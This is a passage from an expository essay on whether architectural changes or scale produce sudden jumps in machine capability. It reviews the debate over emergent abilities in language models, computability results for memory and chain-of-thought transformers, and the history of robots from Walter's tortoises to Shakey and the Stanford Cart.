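The best-studied argument about such jumps concerns language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities it calls emergent, meaning that larger models have them, smaller ones don't, and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On an arithmetic test, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, a common measure of its size). On an exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better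 than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the metric. Arithmetic tests usually give credit only if every digit is right, so a model's chance of passing is roughly its chance of getting one digit right, raised to the power of the number of digits. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), cite results for three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If the answers have three digits and errors are independent, the success rates per digit are about 22%, 43% and 93%. The rate per digit rose by 19 points per doubling of size between the two smaller models and by 13 points per doubling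 after that, so progress per digit did not speed up. Much of the apparent jump comes from cubing these rates and from the lack of any model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers by counting wrong symbols instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong, and the jump became a smooth rise. With more test questions, even the small models scored better than chance under the original method. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also deliberately produced new "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks, for instance by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

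Wei and colleagues had already written that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual gains, but they thought this explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, because a model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability. They claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were artefacts, not that language models can have none. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully ruled out emergence.

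Later work supports that reservation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and scored them on a continuous measure, the probability they gave to the right answer. It still found a tipping point when the models' general error in predicting text fell to a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes that occur together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

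#### Chance differences between training runs

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. For each network size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. These groups also appeared under a continuous measure of error, so the pass mark had not created them.

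Most studies train only one model of each size, so the result at each size depends on whether that model happens to fall into the successful group. The curve jumps when a successful network follows an unsuccessful one. The same experiment gave smooth curves with some random starts and sudden jumps with others, while the share of successful networks mostly grew gradually with size. Zhao and colleagues therefore disagree with both sides. They argue that the difference between a network that has the ability and one that lacks it is real, but that the size at which a single series of models jumps is partly luck.

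In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what changes inside a model during such a jump. They used language models of five sizes, with ten random starts for each, and checked when in training each model learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some small models never did, and larger ones learned it sooner on average. In the training run they plotted, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two successive saved copies of the model. At the same point, the model had learned new *attention patterns*, which determine which earlier words it draws on. When the researchers transplanted these patterns into the copy from just before the rise, it recovered most of the later performance. This is good evidence of an abrupt internal change during training, but it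 doesn't show that ability jumps from one model size to the next.

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, object to calling a jump in scores emergence. In physics, a property is emergent if a simpler description of the whole predicts its behaviour, as pressure and volume do for a gas without any account of its molecules. Such a property doesn't have to appear suddenly. A sudden gain also doesn't prove that a network has reorganised itself, because any program that works only when complete will improve suddenly once someone adds what they call "a final control loop". Researchers therefore have to look inside the network to find out whether it has reorganised. The objection matters less when the question is what range of behaviour a system has, because a robot that starts to walk when an engineer adds the last missing loop has gained a new behaviour whether or not the change counts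 as emergence.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody can yet say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that performance on particular tasks more often than not does not follow a predictable curve as models grow, so researchers may have no reliable trend against which to measure a jump.

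### From scale to architecture

Almost all of this evidence concerns scale. Researchers made one kind of network larger or trained it for longer, but did not compare different control architectures. The effects of scale and architecture are easy to confuse. For example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture, which reads text in only one direction, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, after about eight times as much training computation. A two-way model might have succeeded sooner, but GPT-3's failure did not show that the task required one.

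Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment bears more directly on architecture, because the number of layers limits how many operations a network can perform in sequence. Networks with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. When the researchers deepened the networks, the best performance jumped at three layers, where highly successful networks first appeared. The share of training runs that produced such networks then grew gradually with further depth.

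The warnings about metrics apply fully to changes in architecture, since a pass mark exaggerates an improvement whatever its cause. Schaeffer and colleagues induced artificial jumps in three different kinds of network. The warning about chance also applies, because a researcher who trains each architecture only once may be comparing a lucky network with an unlucky one.

Researchers can check for a sudden jump between a small and a large model by training models of intermediate size and seeing whether their abilities fall in between. This works less well for changes of architecture, because many have no intermediate version. A controller, for example, either has a memory or lacks one. Some difference in performance between the old and new designs is then unavoidable, so researchers need to compare it with the improvement that better programming, more data or a faster computer would have brought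 to the old design.

### What a step-change claim needs

Showing that a new architecture caused a sudden jump requires at least a metric chosen in advance, data from before and after the change, and a comparison that holds other factors constant.

Fixing the metric beforehand matters because searching through enough results will turn up a jump by luck. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench offers at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, or nearly 90,000 combinations. A good choice combines a pass mark, such as tables cleared, with a continuous measure, such as correct steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a claim is stronger if the jump persists when the metric, the test items and the task wording are changed, and if researchers can identify a mechanism behind it.

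Data from before the change are needed to establish the trend, and a few points are rarely enough. Data from afterwards are needed to tell a one-off from a lasting advance. After the great Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. After the ceramic superconductor of 1987, progress in superconducting temperature sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Comparisons of trained controllers also need several training runs for each controller.

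The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because so much else usually changes along with the controller. Suppose a robot keeps the same body and camera, and an experimenter tests every combination of two controllers and two computers. With invented success rates, the results might be:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 20% | 30% |
| New controller | 25% | 70% |

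The controller alone adds 5 points and the computer alone adds 10, while the other 35 appear only when the robot has both. A historian usually has only the 20% and 70% figures, and so might credit the new controller with all 50 points. For the robots of 1970, the figures for each change alone aren't in any archive, but an experimenter could still get them by rebuilding or simulating the machines.

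## What theory says a new architecture can add

Mathematicians can isolate the effect of architecture without building anything. They keep the body, the sensors and the task fixed, change how the controller works, and count or prove what it can then do. The simplest change is to add memory to a controller that had none.

### One bit of memory

Suppose a robot has a sensor that reports one of three inputs (dark, flash or touch) and can take four actions (wait, beep, drive or turn). A reactive controller for this robot is a list with one action for each input. With four choices for each of three inputs, there are 4³ = 64 such lists.

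Adding one bit of memory gives the controller a switch that it can read and set. The list then needs six entries, one for each combination of input and switch position. Each entry specifies one of four actions and one of two new switch positions, so it has eight possible forms. That gives 8⁶ = 262,144 controllers, 4,096 times as many as without the switch.

If the switch starts in the off position, 36,352 of these controllers either never turn it on or act the same way in both positions, so they only duplicate the 64 reactive controllers. Any two of the other 225,792 respond differently to at least one sequence of inputs. This is the number of additional rules the robot could follow, but most of them would be useless.

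One of the new rules is to beep at every second flash. No reactive controller can follow this rule. The first and second flashes produce the same sensor reading, and the same input always produces the same action, so the robot beeps at both or at neither. With a switch, the following entries are enough to follow the rule. The entries for touch can be anything if nobody touches the robot.

| Switch | Input | Action | New switch position |
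|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Flash | Wait | On |
| On | Flash | Beep | Off |
| Either | Dark | Wait | Unchanged |

A reactive controller that saw the last ten inputs instead of one still could not solve the problem, because the previous flash may have come before those ten. Beeping at every third flash requires three distinguishable memory states, so it needs a second bit.

The proof assumes that the robot's actions do not change what it senses. A robot with a better sensor could respond to the first flash by rolling onto a white tile, and then beep only at flashes it sees from a white tile. It would have no internal memory, but its position would record that it had already seen a flash.

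### Counters, stacks and tapes

A controller with a fixed number of memory states is called a *finite-state machine*. Theorists rank machines by the *languages* they recognise. A language is a set of sequences of symbols, such as all sequences with an even number of flashes. A machine recognises a language if it accepts every sequence in the set and rejects all others. The best-known ranking is the Chomsky hierarchy, in which each step up requires a more flexible memory.

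Suppose a robot drives some number of steps down a corridor and must then drive the same number back. There are 101 possible outward trips of 0 to 100 steps, so a controller with 100 states must end at least two of them in the same state. It will drive the same distance back after both trips, so it gets at least one wrong. A controller with more states can handle longer trips, but any finite number of states will fail if the corridor is long enough.

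A *stack* removes this limit. It is a memory that can hold any number of items, but the machine can read only the top one and must remove it to reach the one below. The robot adds an item for each step out and removes one for each step back. It can also retrace a winding route out of a maze, because the last turn it recorded is the first it needs. But it cannot then drive the route again from the entrance in the original order, because the first turn is at the bottom of the stack and the robot must discard all the others to reach it. A *Turing machine* can do this because it can move in either direction along an endless tape, reading and rewriting symbols. Each kind of machine can do everything the simpler ones can, since a tape can serve as a stack and a machine can leave its stack unused.

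Barron and colleagues base their approach to brains partly on this hierarchy. They note that finite-state and Turing machines differ in power largely because of how the available memory can shape control flow, so they also compare nervous systems by their memory and control flow.

No physical machine has an endless tape, however, so a real computer is strictly a finite-state machine with an enormous number of states (2¹⁰⁰⁰ for a memory of only 1,000 bits). The differences between the levels are absolute only for tasks of unlimited length. A finite-state machine can handle a corridor of at most 1,000 steps, but an engineer who wires each state separately has to build about 1,000 of them, while a counter needs only ten bits. For tasks of bounded length, a better architecture therefore reduces the number of parts a behaviour requires, sometimes by enough to make it practical to build for the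 first time.

### One machine that can be any of them

Each of the six entries in the one-bit controller takes three bits, two for the action and one for the switch. The whole controller therefore takes 18 bits, which again gives 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible controllers. An engineer can build a single circuit that looks up the right entry in an 18-bit store and carries it out. Rewriting the store turns the circuit into any of the other controllers without rewiring it.

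A stored-program computer can imitate controllers of every kind, within the limits of its memory and speed. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that one fixed machine can read a description of any other Turing machine and imitate it step by step, and ordinary computers work on the same principle.

A purpose-built circuit could produce any single behaviour that a computer can, and would usually be faster. The computer's advantage is that the same robot can switch from following lines to stacking blocks, and that trying a new behaviour means writing a program instead of soldering. This is the best theoretical support for Moravec's remark about robots.

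The same argument makes it harder to credit later architectures with a similar leap. Barron and colleagues write that in a stored-program computer, the architecture can be specified "virtually rather than physically". Layered reflexes, neural networks and transformers all run as programs on such computers, so none of them can do anything the computer could not already do with enough memory and time. They can only change how much it does with a given amount of memory and time, and how easily people or training procedures find good programs for it.

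### What transformers gain from intermediate steps

Theorists have worked out the effect of adding a memory to transformers, a modern architecture. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions in the text at once. This makes it fast to train, but the number of operations it can perform in sequence stays the same however long the input is. If it writes intermediate steps before answering, it reads the original input and everything it has written so far before producing each new word. The text then works as a memory and lets the transformer perform more operations in sequence. Today's reasoning models write very long chains of such steps.

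Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the gain from chain of thought depends on how the number of steps grows with input length.

| Growth in steps | Steps when n = 1,000, for illustration | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in the class TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Little more, if anything |
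| Linear | About 1,000 | Whatever a finite-state machine can, or a Turing machine in linear time |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000 (for n²) | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, using gates for "and", "or", "not" and majority votes. In an earlier paper, *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), the same two researchers attributed this limit to doing computations in parallel rather than one after another. They expected any architecture that engineers can train at massive scale to have similar limits.

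*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a shell game with five cups. A finite-state machine can follow the ball through any number of swaps with only five states, one for each position of the ball. A transformer that answers immediately probably cannot do this for games of every length, because the effect of each swap depends on the ones before it. If it can write intermediate steps, it can process the swaps one at a time. At each step it looks up the next swap in the input, reads the ball's previous position from the last word it wrote, and writes the new position. A game of n swaps takes n + 1 steps.

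The transformer imitates a Turing machine on the same principle, although it has no tape to rewrite. At every step it writes a note of the symbol it would have put on the tape and the direction it would have moved. To find the symbol at its current position, it adds up all the moves so far to work out where it is, searches for its most recent note from that position, and reads the symbol from that note.

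Merrill and Sabharwal's results assume that the transformer's numbers have more digits as the text gets longer, just enough to keep track of positions. Their proofs of what transformers can do also assume that attention is divided equally among the best-matching positions (real models use graded weights), that each position looks only at earlier ones, and that layer normalisation, a standard component, takes a slightly more general form. The upper limits on what transformers can do hold without these last three assumptions.

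The upper limits matter for the shell game only if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that includes every finite-state task. Most theorists believe it is, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), notes that nobody has even proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. The survey also reports that transformers with a fixed number of digits fall into a weaker class that lacks majority votes, even with logarithmically many steps. A machine in that class cannot tell whether a long sequence contains an even or odd number of flashes.

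The change from no loop to a loop is sharp, but the gains from more steps are gradual. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that if the permitted number of steps is at least n, raising that number to a power even slightly above 1 always makes some new problem solvable. For example, some problems can be solved with n^1.01 steps but not with n. The number of steps is therefore a resource like computing time. There is no point at which further steps stop helping, and no special number at which a transformer suddenly becomes a general reasoner.

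Combining two architectures can also add abilities that neither has alone. Some recurrent networks can follow the shell game because they update a memory as they read, but the memory has a fixed size, so they cannot look up an arbitrary item in a very long list. Transformers can look up the item but probably cannot follow the game. Merrill and colleagues proved that a network with both kinds of layer can solve a task that neither kind can solve alone. The network reads a long list and five pointers to places in it, follows a series of swaps among the pointers, and then reports the item that the first pointer now points to. The proof that transformers alone cannot do this again depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹.

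### What no program can overcome

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described a limit that applies to controllers of any architecture. His *law of requisite variety* concerns a regulator meant to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) relates the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a signal.

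Suppose parcels arrive on a shelf 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 cm to the left of its centre. A robot may push each parcel once, by 1, 3 or 5 cm to the right. With the best possible program, half of the parcels end up in the centre and half stop 1 cm short. Parcels that start in different places and are pushed the same distance end up in different places. With three possible distances, parcels from at most three of the six starting places can therefore reach the same spot, so there must be at least two final positions.

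Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states the general rule as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

Here V is variety, which can be measured in bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. D is the set of disturbances, R the regulator's responses, E the outcomes, and K any variety that the surroundings remove passively. For the parcels, V(D) is about 2.6 bits and V(R) about 1.6, which leaves one bit, or two final positions. A groove in the shelf that guides any parcel within 1 cm of the centre into place would remove the remaining bit, so the robot would not need a better controller.

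Sensors impose a similar limit. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version of the law in which the available information limits how well a regulator can choose the right action. If the robot's sensor can only distinguish the three nearer starting places from the three farther ones, the program can at best choose one push for each group, and the parcels will still end up in at least three different positions. A larger memory would help only if the parcels arrived in some predictable order.

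Principia Cybernetica Web also raises the objection that a bacterium finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment with only two actions, moving randomly more often or less often. The parcel robot suggests part of the answer. If it is allowed to look again and push a second time, it can centre every parcel, because a 1 cm push corrects any error left by the first. This takes more time but no memory. A controller can produce many different effects by repeating a few simple actions, so the law has to apply to whole sequences of actions.

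Robots often lack time to compute. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. At an assumed 100 steps per second, a million steps would take nearly three hours, while a robot that slips on a staircase has less than a second to respond. In the theory of computation, a Turing machine succeeds if it eventually gives the right answer, even if that answer comes too late to keep the robot from falling.

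### Finding the controller

A controller that is possible may still be hard to find. With one bit of memory, the robot has 262,144 possible controllers, and 64 of them beep correctly at every second flash if nobody touches it. Finding one by random trial would take 4,096 attempts on average. With a second bit of memory, the robot has 2⁴⁸ possible controllers, or about 281 trillion. Every addition that makes new behaviour possible also enlarges the space that a programmer or training procedure has to search. Training avoids blind search by improving a controller gradually, but this works only if a partly correct controller scores better than a useless one. Barron and colleagues mention a similar difficulty in their account of brains, which is that recurrent networks are harder to train.

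Merrill and Sabharwal draw the same distinction for transformers. Their upper limits also apply to trained networks, but their constructions do not show that training will find the solutions. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this gap with *StateBench*, a test that requires a network to track variables through a series of changes. The hardest tasks involve swaps, as in the shell game. In theory, one type of recurrent network can solve all the tasks at any length. The researchers trained such networks on sequences of 8 to 256 changes. The networks learned the swaps perfectly at those lengths, but their performance declined on sequences more than about ten times longer. Training had found a controller that worked only up to a limited length, although the theory guarantees that a general one exists.

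In the same experiments, a simpler type of recurrent network succeeded on tasks that require telling odd counts from even ones, which earlier researchers had proved such networks cannot do. The proof assumed exact arithmetic, so it does not cover networks run on real computers, which round their numbers. The new paper shows how a network can use this rounding to alternate between two states. Other researchers have trained several architectures on grammars from each level of the Chomsky hierarchy to see how much of its theoretical range each one learns.

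The mathematics therefore supports sharp steps in what a system can do in principle, such as those from the first bit of memory, the stored program and the transformer's loop, but it does not predict when built systems will use them. Turing described his universal machine more than thirty years before the Californian laboratories connected robots to computers. The delay was shorter for transformers, which have had the necessary loop since their introduction in 2017 because they write text one word at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal cite papers from 2021 and 2022 for the practice of letting transformers write out intermediate steps.

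## Robots before and after computer control, 1949 to 2000

Moravec dated the jump in robot behaviour to about 1970. Surviving notes, photographs and technical reports are enough to compare what robots did before and after that date, but their builders rarely recorded how often the robots failed.

### Robots without computers

William Grey Walter, a physiologist in Bristol who studied the brain's electrical activity, had built two robot "tortoises" by the end of 1949. He could not build a machine with as many parts as a brain, so he wanted to test whether complicated behaviour might depend less on the number of parts than on the connections between them, now called architecture. By his count, even two elements could work in seven ways: neither active, only the first, only the second, both independently, the first driving the second, the second driving the first, or each driving the other.

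Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* uses Walter's unpublished notes to explain how the tortoises worked. Each had two vacuum tubes, which amplified the signal from a light sensor. The sensor turned with the front wheel, so it always pointed in the direction of travel. A switch closed when the shell touched something. These parts gave each tortoise four patterns of behaviour.

| Situation | What the circuit does | What the tortoise does |
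|---|---|---|
| No light in view | Runs the steering motor continuously and the drive motor at half speed | Loops slowly across the floor |
| Moderate light | Amplifies the signal through both valves, which stops the steering | Drives at full speed towards the light |
| Very bright light | Gets a strong enough signal from one valve to restart the steering | Veers away |
| Shell touches something | Feeds the second valve's output back into the first, so the motors switch about once a second | Pushes, turns and recoils until free, whatever lights are in view |

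The last pattern supports Walter's idea, because one extra connection turns the two valves from an amplifier into an oscillator and the tortoise does something new. The oscillation continues for one more cycle after the shell swings free, so the tortoise has a trace of memory and is not purely reactive.

Holland checked Walter's claims against long-exposure photographs that recorded the tortoises' paths as trails of light from candles they carried. The trails clearly show tortoises exploring, approaching lights and entering their lit hutch. They do not prove that bright light repelled the tortoises, since one that kept losing and finding a lamp would circle it in much the same way. Walter also described a tortoise's "dance" in front of a mirror and likened it to self-recognition, but the surviving mirror photograph shows a different movement. A BBC newsreel from about 1950 is even less reliable.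 One tortoise in it fails to avoid obstacles, part of the film runs at double speed, and someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to make the final run home look straight.

Walter's most ambitious design was meant to let the tortoises recharge themselves. As a battery ran down, the valves would amplify less, so the lamp in the hutch would stop repelling the tortoise and draw it in to the charger. Once the battery was full, the lamp's brightness would drive the tortoise out again. Holland found no record of the full cycle ever working. Walter admitted that most of the tortoises, left alone, would "perish by the wayside". The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charger to the replacement hutch.

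Walter also built a robot that could learn. *Mobile Robots* (Moravec, 1984) describes how an experimenter would repeatedly make a loud noise and then kick the robot's shell, until the noise alone made it take avoiding action. The robot stored the association as an electric charge. Robots were therefore capable of simple learning about twenty years before Moravec's jump.

The Johns Hopkins Beast of the early 1960s came closer to keeping itself charged. *The Hopkins Beast*, a caption by Moravec, says that it wandered white hallways, using sonar to stay in the middle, until its batteries ran low. It then used light sensors to look for the black cover plate of a wall outlet, plugged itself in by feel with a special arm, and went back to patrolling once it had recharged. A few dozen transistors produced the cycle that Walter had wanted, in a working building, although Moravec does not report how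 often the robot completed it.

Other universities copied the Beast. According to Moravec, some copies had television cameras connected to special circuits, and some had extra movements such as "shake to untangle arm". A few robots therefore had cameras without computers, but Moravec does not say what the cameras let them do. That information would help separate the camera's effect from the computer's.

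### The first robots with computers

In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, connected a computer to a mechanical hand that had touch sensors but no television camera. The hand groped across a table for blocks and put them into a box. Ernst's robot shows that computer control began well before 1970 and could produce new behaviour without television pictures. But the robot also had a hand that could grasp things, which the tortoises lacked, so both the body and the controller had changed.

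Few people could repeat such experiments at the time. Moravec writes that until the mid-1960s, computers were too rare and expensive for anything as frivolous as robots. From about 1965, researchers connected computers to both arms and cameras, and simplified the problem by using bright blocks on a dark tabletop.

The Stanford Cart's only sensor was a television camera. Researchers gave it three main programs before its working life ended in 1980. The first followed a white line without stopping. The second drove straight down a road by tracking points on the horizon, in bursts of 1 to 10 metres with 15-second pauses for computation. The third crossed a cluttered room or loading dock by building a three-dimensional map of the obstacles. It moved the Cart one metre at a time and computed for about 15 minutes before each move. A run took about five hours, which was how long the batteries lasted.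 In 1984 Moravec gave the distance as about 20 metres, and in 2000 he gave it as 30 metres, or about 10 centimetres a minute.

#### How Shakey worked

Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels with a camera, a rangefinder and touch-sensitive whiskers. It had no arm and moved objects by pushing them. SRI worked on it from 1966 to 1972 and completed two versions of the system. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, describes the second, finished in 1971, which had five levels:

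1. The vehicle, with its radio link to the computer.
2. Low-level actions, which were single movements such as rolling forward or tilting the camera.
3. Intermediate-level actions, which were complete skills such as pushing a box or going through a doorway.
4. STRIPS, a planning program that arranged these skills in a sequence to reach a goal.
5. PLANEX, a program that carried out the plan and checked its progress.

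Each intermediate-level action was a list of conditions, each paired with an action. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the list for going through a doorway. If the robot is in front of an open door, it drives through. If it is only near an open door, it lines itself up. If it is near a door that may be open or closed, it takes a picture, and if the door is closed, it gives up. In any other situation, it drives to a point near the door. The program carries out the first action whose condition holds and then starts again from the top, so if the robot slips out of line, the next pass lines it up again.

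STRIPS used a description of the rooms written as statements in formal logic. For each skill, it also had a list of the statements that had to be true beforehand and those that would become true or false afterwards. Shakey could block a door with a box, for example, only if it was in the same room as the box, the box was pushable, and the door was clear. STRIPS searched for a skill that would achieve the goal, treated that skill's unmet conditions as new goals, and continued until it reached conditions that already held.

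After each of the resulting steps, PLANEX looked for the step closest to the goal whose conditions were now met and carried it out. It could therefore repeat a step that had failed or skip one that luck had made unnecessary.

#### An experiment with a blocked door

*Research and Applications*, the report by Raphael, Duda and colleagues on their work in 1970 and 1971, describes a planned experiment to test all these levels together. The published steps are therefore what the team expected to happen. Nilsson notes that the team later carried out the experiment and filmed it.

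1. An operator types an instruction in English to block a certain door in the "clock room" with a certain box. Shakey starts two rooms away.
2. STRIPS, working from 170 logical statements about the rooms, finds a plan with five steps: go to the first door, go through it into a middle room, go to the next door, go through that into the clock room, and push the box in front of the target door. It stores a general version of this plan, with blanks in place of the names of rooms, doors and boxes.
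3. Shakey does not know what the middle room contains, so it takes a picture through the doorway before entering. The way is clear.
4. The experimenters put a new box in front of the next door. Shakey's vision program finds the box, measures it, and adds both the box and the blocked door to the description.
5. PLANEX fills in the blanks of the stored plan differently and finds another route to the clock room. Shakey takes it, then pushes the chosen box round another one and up to the target door.
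6. The operator tells Shakey to clear the door that the experimenters blocked. STRIPS reuses the first four steps of the stored plan, with different rooms, and adds only a step for pushing the box away.

The clock room had four doors and two boxes that Shakey could push, so the same stored plan would have worked for eight different tasks of blocking a door with a box. Nothing in the accounts of the tortoises or the Beast resembles this. Those robots could take a different path round an obstacle, but nobody could type in a new goal for them.

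Most of these abilities are things Shakey demonstrated or could possibly do. Moravec wrote that the robot "physically ran very rarely". It took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene, and it performed its most impressive feat, using the ramp to reach a block on a platform, only in separate pieces. Edward Feigenbaum, a contributor to Kuipers and colleagues' article, guessed that Shakey travelled less than a kilometre in total.

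The surroundings also had to be simple. SRI's researchers painted the boxes red, grey or white, chose a floor without visible markings and used overhead lighting that almost eliminated shadows. Rodney Brooks writes in *Intelligence Without Reason* that experimenters sometimes moved a block in secret, but usually only once in a run of many hours. Shakey could not see the block move and would at most detect later that something had changed. The Cart worked among ordinary objects, but shadows that moved slowly as the sun crossed the sky were enough to make it lose track of its position.

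### How sudden the change was

| Robot | Control | Sensors | What it did | Speed and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoises, 1949 | Two valves | Light, touch | Explored, approached lights, got round obstacles, entered a hutch | Moved continuously; no record of a full recharging cycle |
| Beast, early 1960s | A few dozen transistors | Sonar, light, touch | Patrolled corridors, found outlets, recharged itself | Moravec gives no success rate |
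| Cart, about 1970 | Remote computer | Camera | Followed a white line | Kept up in real time; more reliable than Shakey |
| Shakey, 1971 | Remote computer | Camera, rangefinder, touch | Went to places and through doors, pushed boxes, blocked and cleared doorways, all in planned sequences | Took about an hour to find a block and a ramp; rarely ran |
| Cart, about 1980 | Remote computer | Camera | Crossed obstacle courses | 30 metres in five hours |

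The number of behaviours doubled in about twenty years, from the four patterns listed in Walter's notes on the tortoise to the eight actions available to STRIPS, which is not a sudden jump. But the number of goals an operator could set did jump, from almost none to every combination of rooms, doors and boxes that STRIPS could handle. The number of goals is closer to what Moravec meant by complexity, and it reflects the main advantage of a stored program.

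Shakey, however, probably worked in a narrower range of circumstances than the earlier robots. The tortoises ran about Walter's house and the Beast patrolled ordinary corridors, while Shakey needed painted boxes and uniform lighting. Shakey was also far slower. Its builders had increased the number of goals a robot could accept at the expense of other features, much as the builders of the *Great Eastern* improved one feature at the expense of others. AI Impacts found the most jumps in metrics that track a single feature, and the number of goals a robot accepts may be another such metric. Nobody can calculate the size of a discontinuity in it, because the record contains too few earlier robots to establish a trend.

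The date is also less clear than Moravec's sentence suggests. A computer controlled a robot hand in 1961, researchers added cameras in about 1965, SRI completed its first robot system in 1969, and the Cart did not cross an obstacle course until about 1980. The year 1970 is a fair midpoint for mobile robots, but the new behaviours appeared over almost two decades.

Raphael and colleagues report that between Shakey's first and second systems, the vehicle stayed largely intact while the team replaced the computer and rewrote the software "from top to bottom". The second version could store general plans and recover from several kinds of error, and Nilsson calls it far more advanced. Better software and a more powerful computer extended what the same robot body could do within about two years. Both versions were computer-controlled, so this improvement did not require another change as fundamental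 as the move from transistors to a computer.

### Why little happened for twenty years

Moravec attributed the slow progress that followed to research robots having only about one MIPS of computing power until 1990. His 2000 article describes what they did as their computing power increased.

| Period | Computing power | What the most advanced research robots did |
|---|---|---|
| About 1980 | About 1 MIPS | Crossed 30 metres of obstacles in five hours |
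| Early 1990s | 10 MIPS | Mapped corridors in two dimensions while driving along them |
| Mid-1990s | 100 MIPS | Found their own way round offices, sometimes for days between confusions |
| 2000 | 1,000 MIPS | Built detailed three-dimensional maps from more than one camera view per second |

The Cart's long pauses show how much computing speed mattered. A one-MIPS computer executes about 900 million instructions in 15 minutes. At 1,000 MIPS, the same work takes less than a second. The obstacle course that took five hours in 1980 would need about 18 seconds of computation in 2000, and the main limit would be how fast the Cart could drive.

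Moravec also estimated that perception requires at least 1,000 MIPS. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image ten times a second, and a computer needs at least a hundred instructions for each of these 10 million detections per second. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a robot has to process images the way an eye does, but it suggests that the robots of the 1970s had a thousandth of the computing power they needed.

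He had given the same explanation in 1984, before the evidence was available. He wrote that convenience features such as operating systems, graphics and electronic mail, along with a growing number of users, had taken up the power of faster hardware, so artificial intelligence programs had gained little. He predicted that visible progress would speed up once those programs got more computing power, and in the 1990s it did. He also expected computers to match human abilities within about twenty years, and to have "fair motor and perceptual competence" within ten. Both forecasts failed, so computing power accounts for the faster progress better than it predicts what robots can do at a given computing speed.

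Some progress also came without faster computers. By 1984, a robot called Neptune could cross a cluttered room in under an hour, five times faster than the Cart. With a ring of sonar sensors instead of cameras, it needed about a tenth of the computation but made a less precise map. A smaller robot with a narrow sonar beam was faster still, but failed when its surroundings became too complicated. Simpler sensors could therefore partly replace computing power in easy enough surroundings.

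This explanation supports the part of Moravec's claim that concerns the range of behaviour computer control made possible. If the programs of 1970 were sound but ran a thousand times too slowly, then the computer had already made the behaviour of the 1990s possible, and robots took twenty years to show it because they needed faster computers. Barron and colleagues describe a similar delay in the evolution of nervous systems.

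The clearest rise in what robots demonstrably did came in the 1990s, when they had been under computer control for over twenty years, which undermines the idea that computer control caused a sudden jump. Someone who knew only when the behaviours appeared would credit the faster processors of 1990 and see little reason to single out 1970. The effects of computer control and processor speed also cannot be separated, because a fast processor is no use to a robot without a program, and the Cart's program was of little practical use without a fast processor.

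### A new architecture that needed little computing

In the mid-1980s, Brooks and his colleagues at MIT changed how robot control was organised, which provides a second test of whether computing power held robots back. If it did, a new architecture on weak processors should have achieved little.

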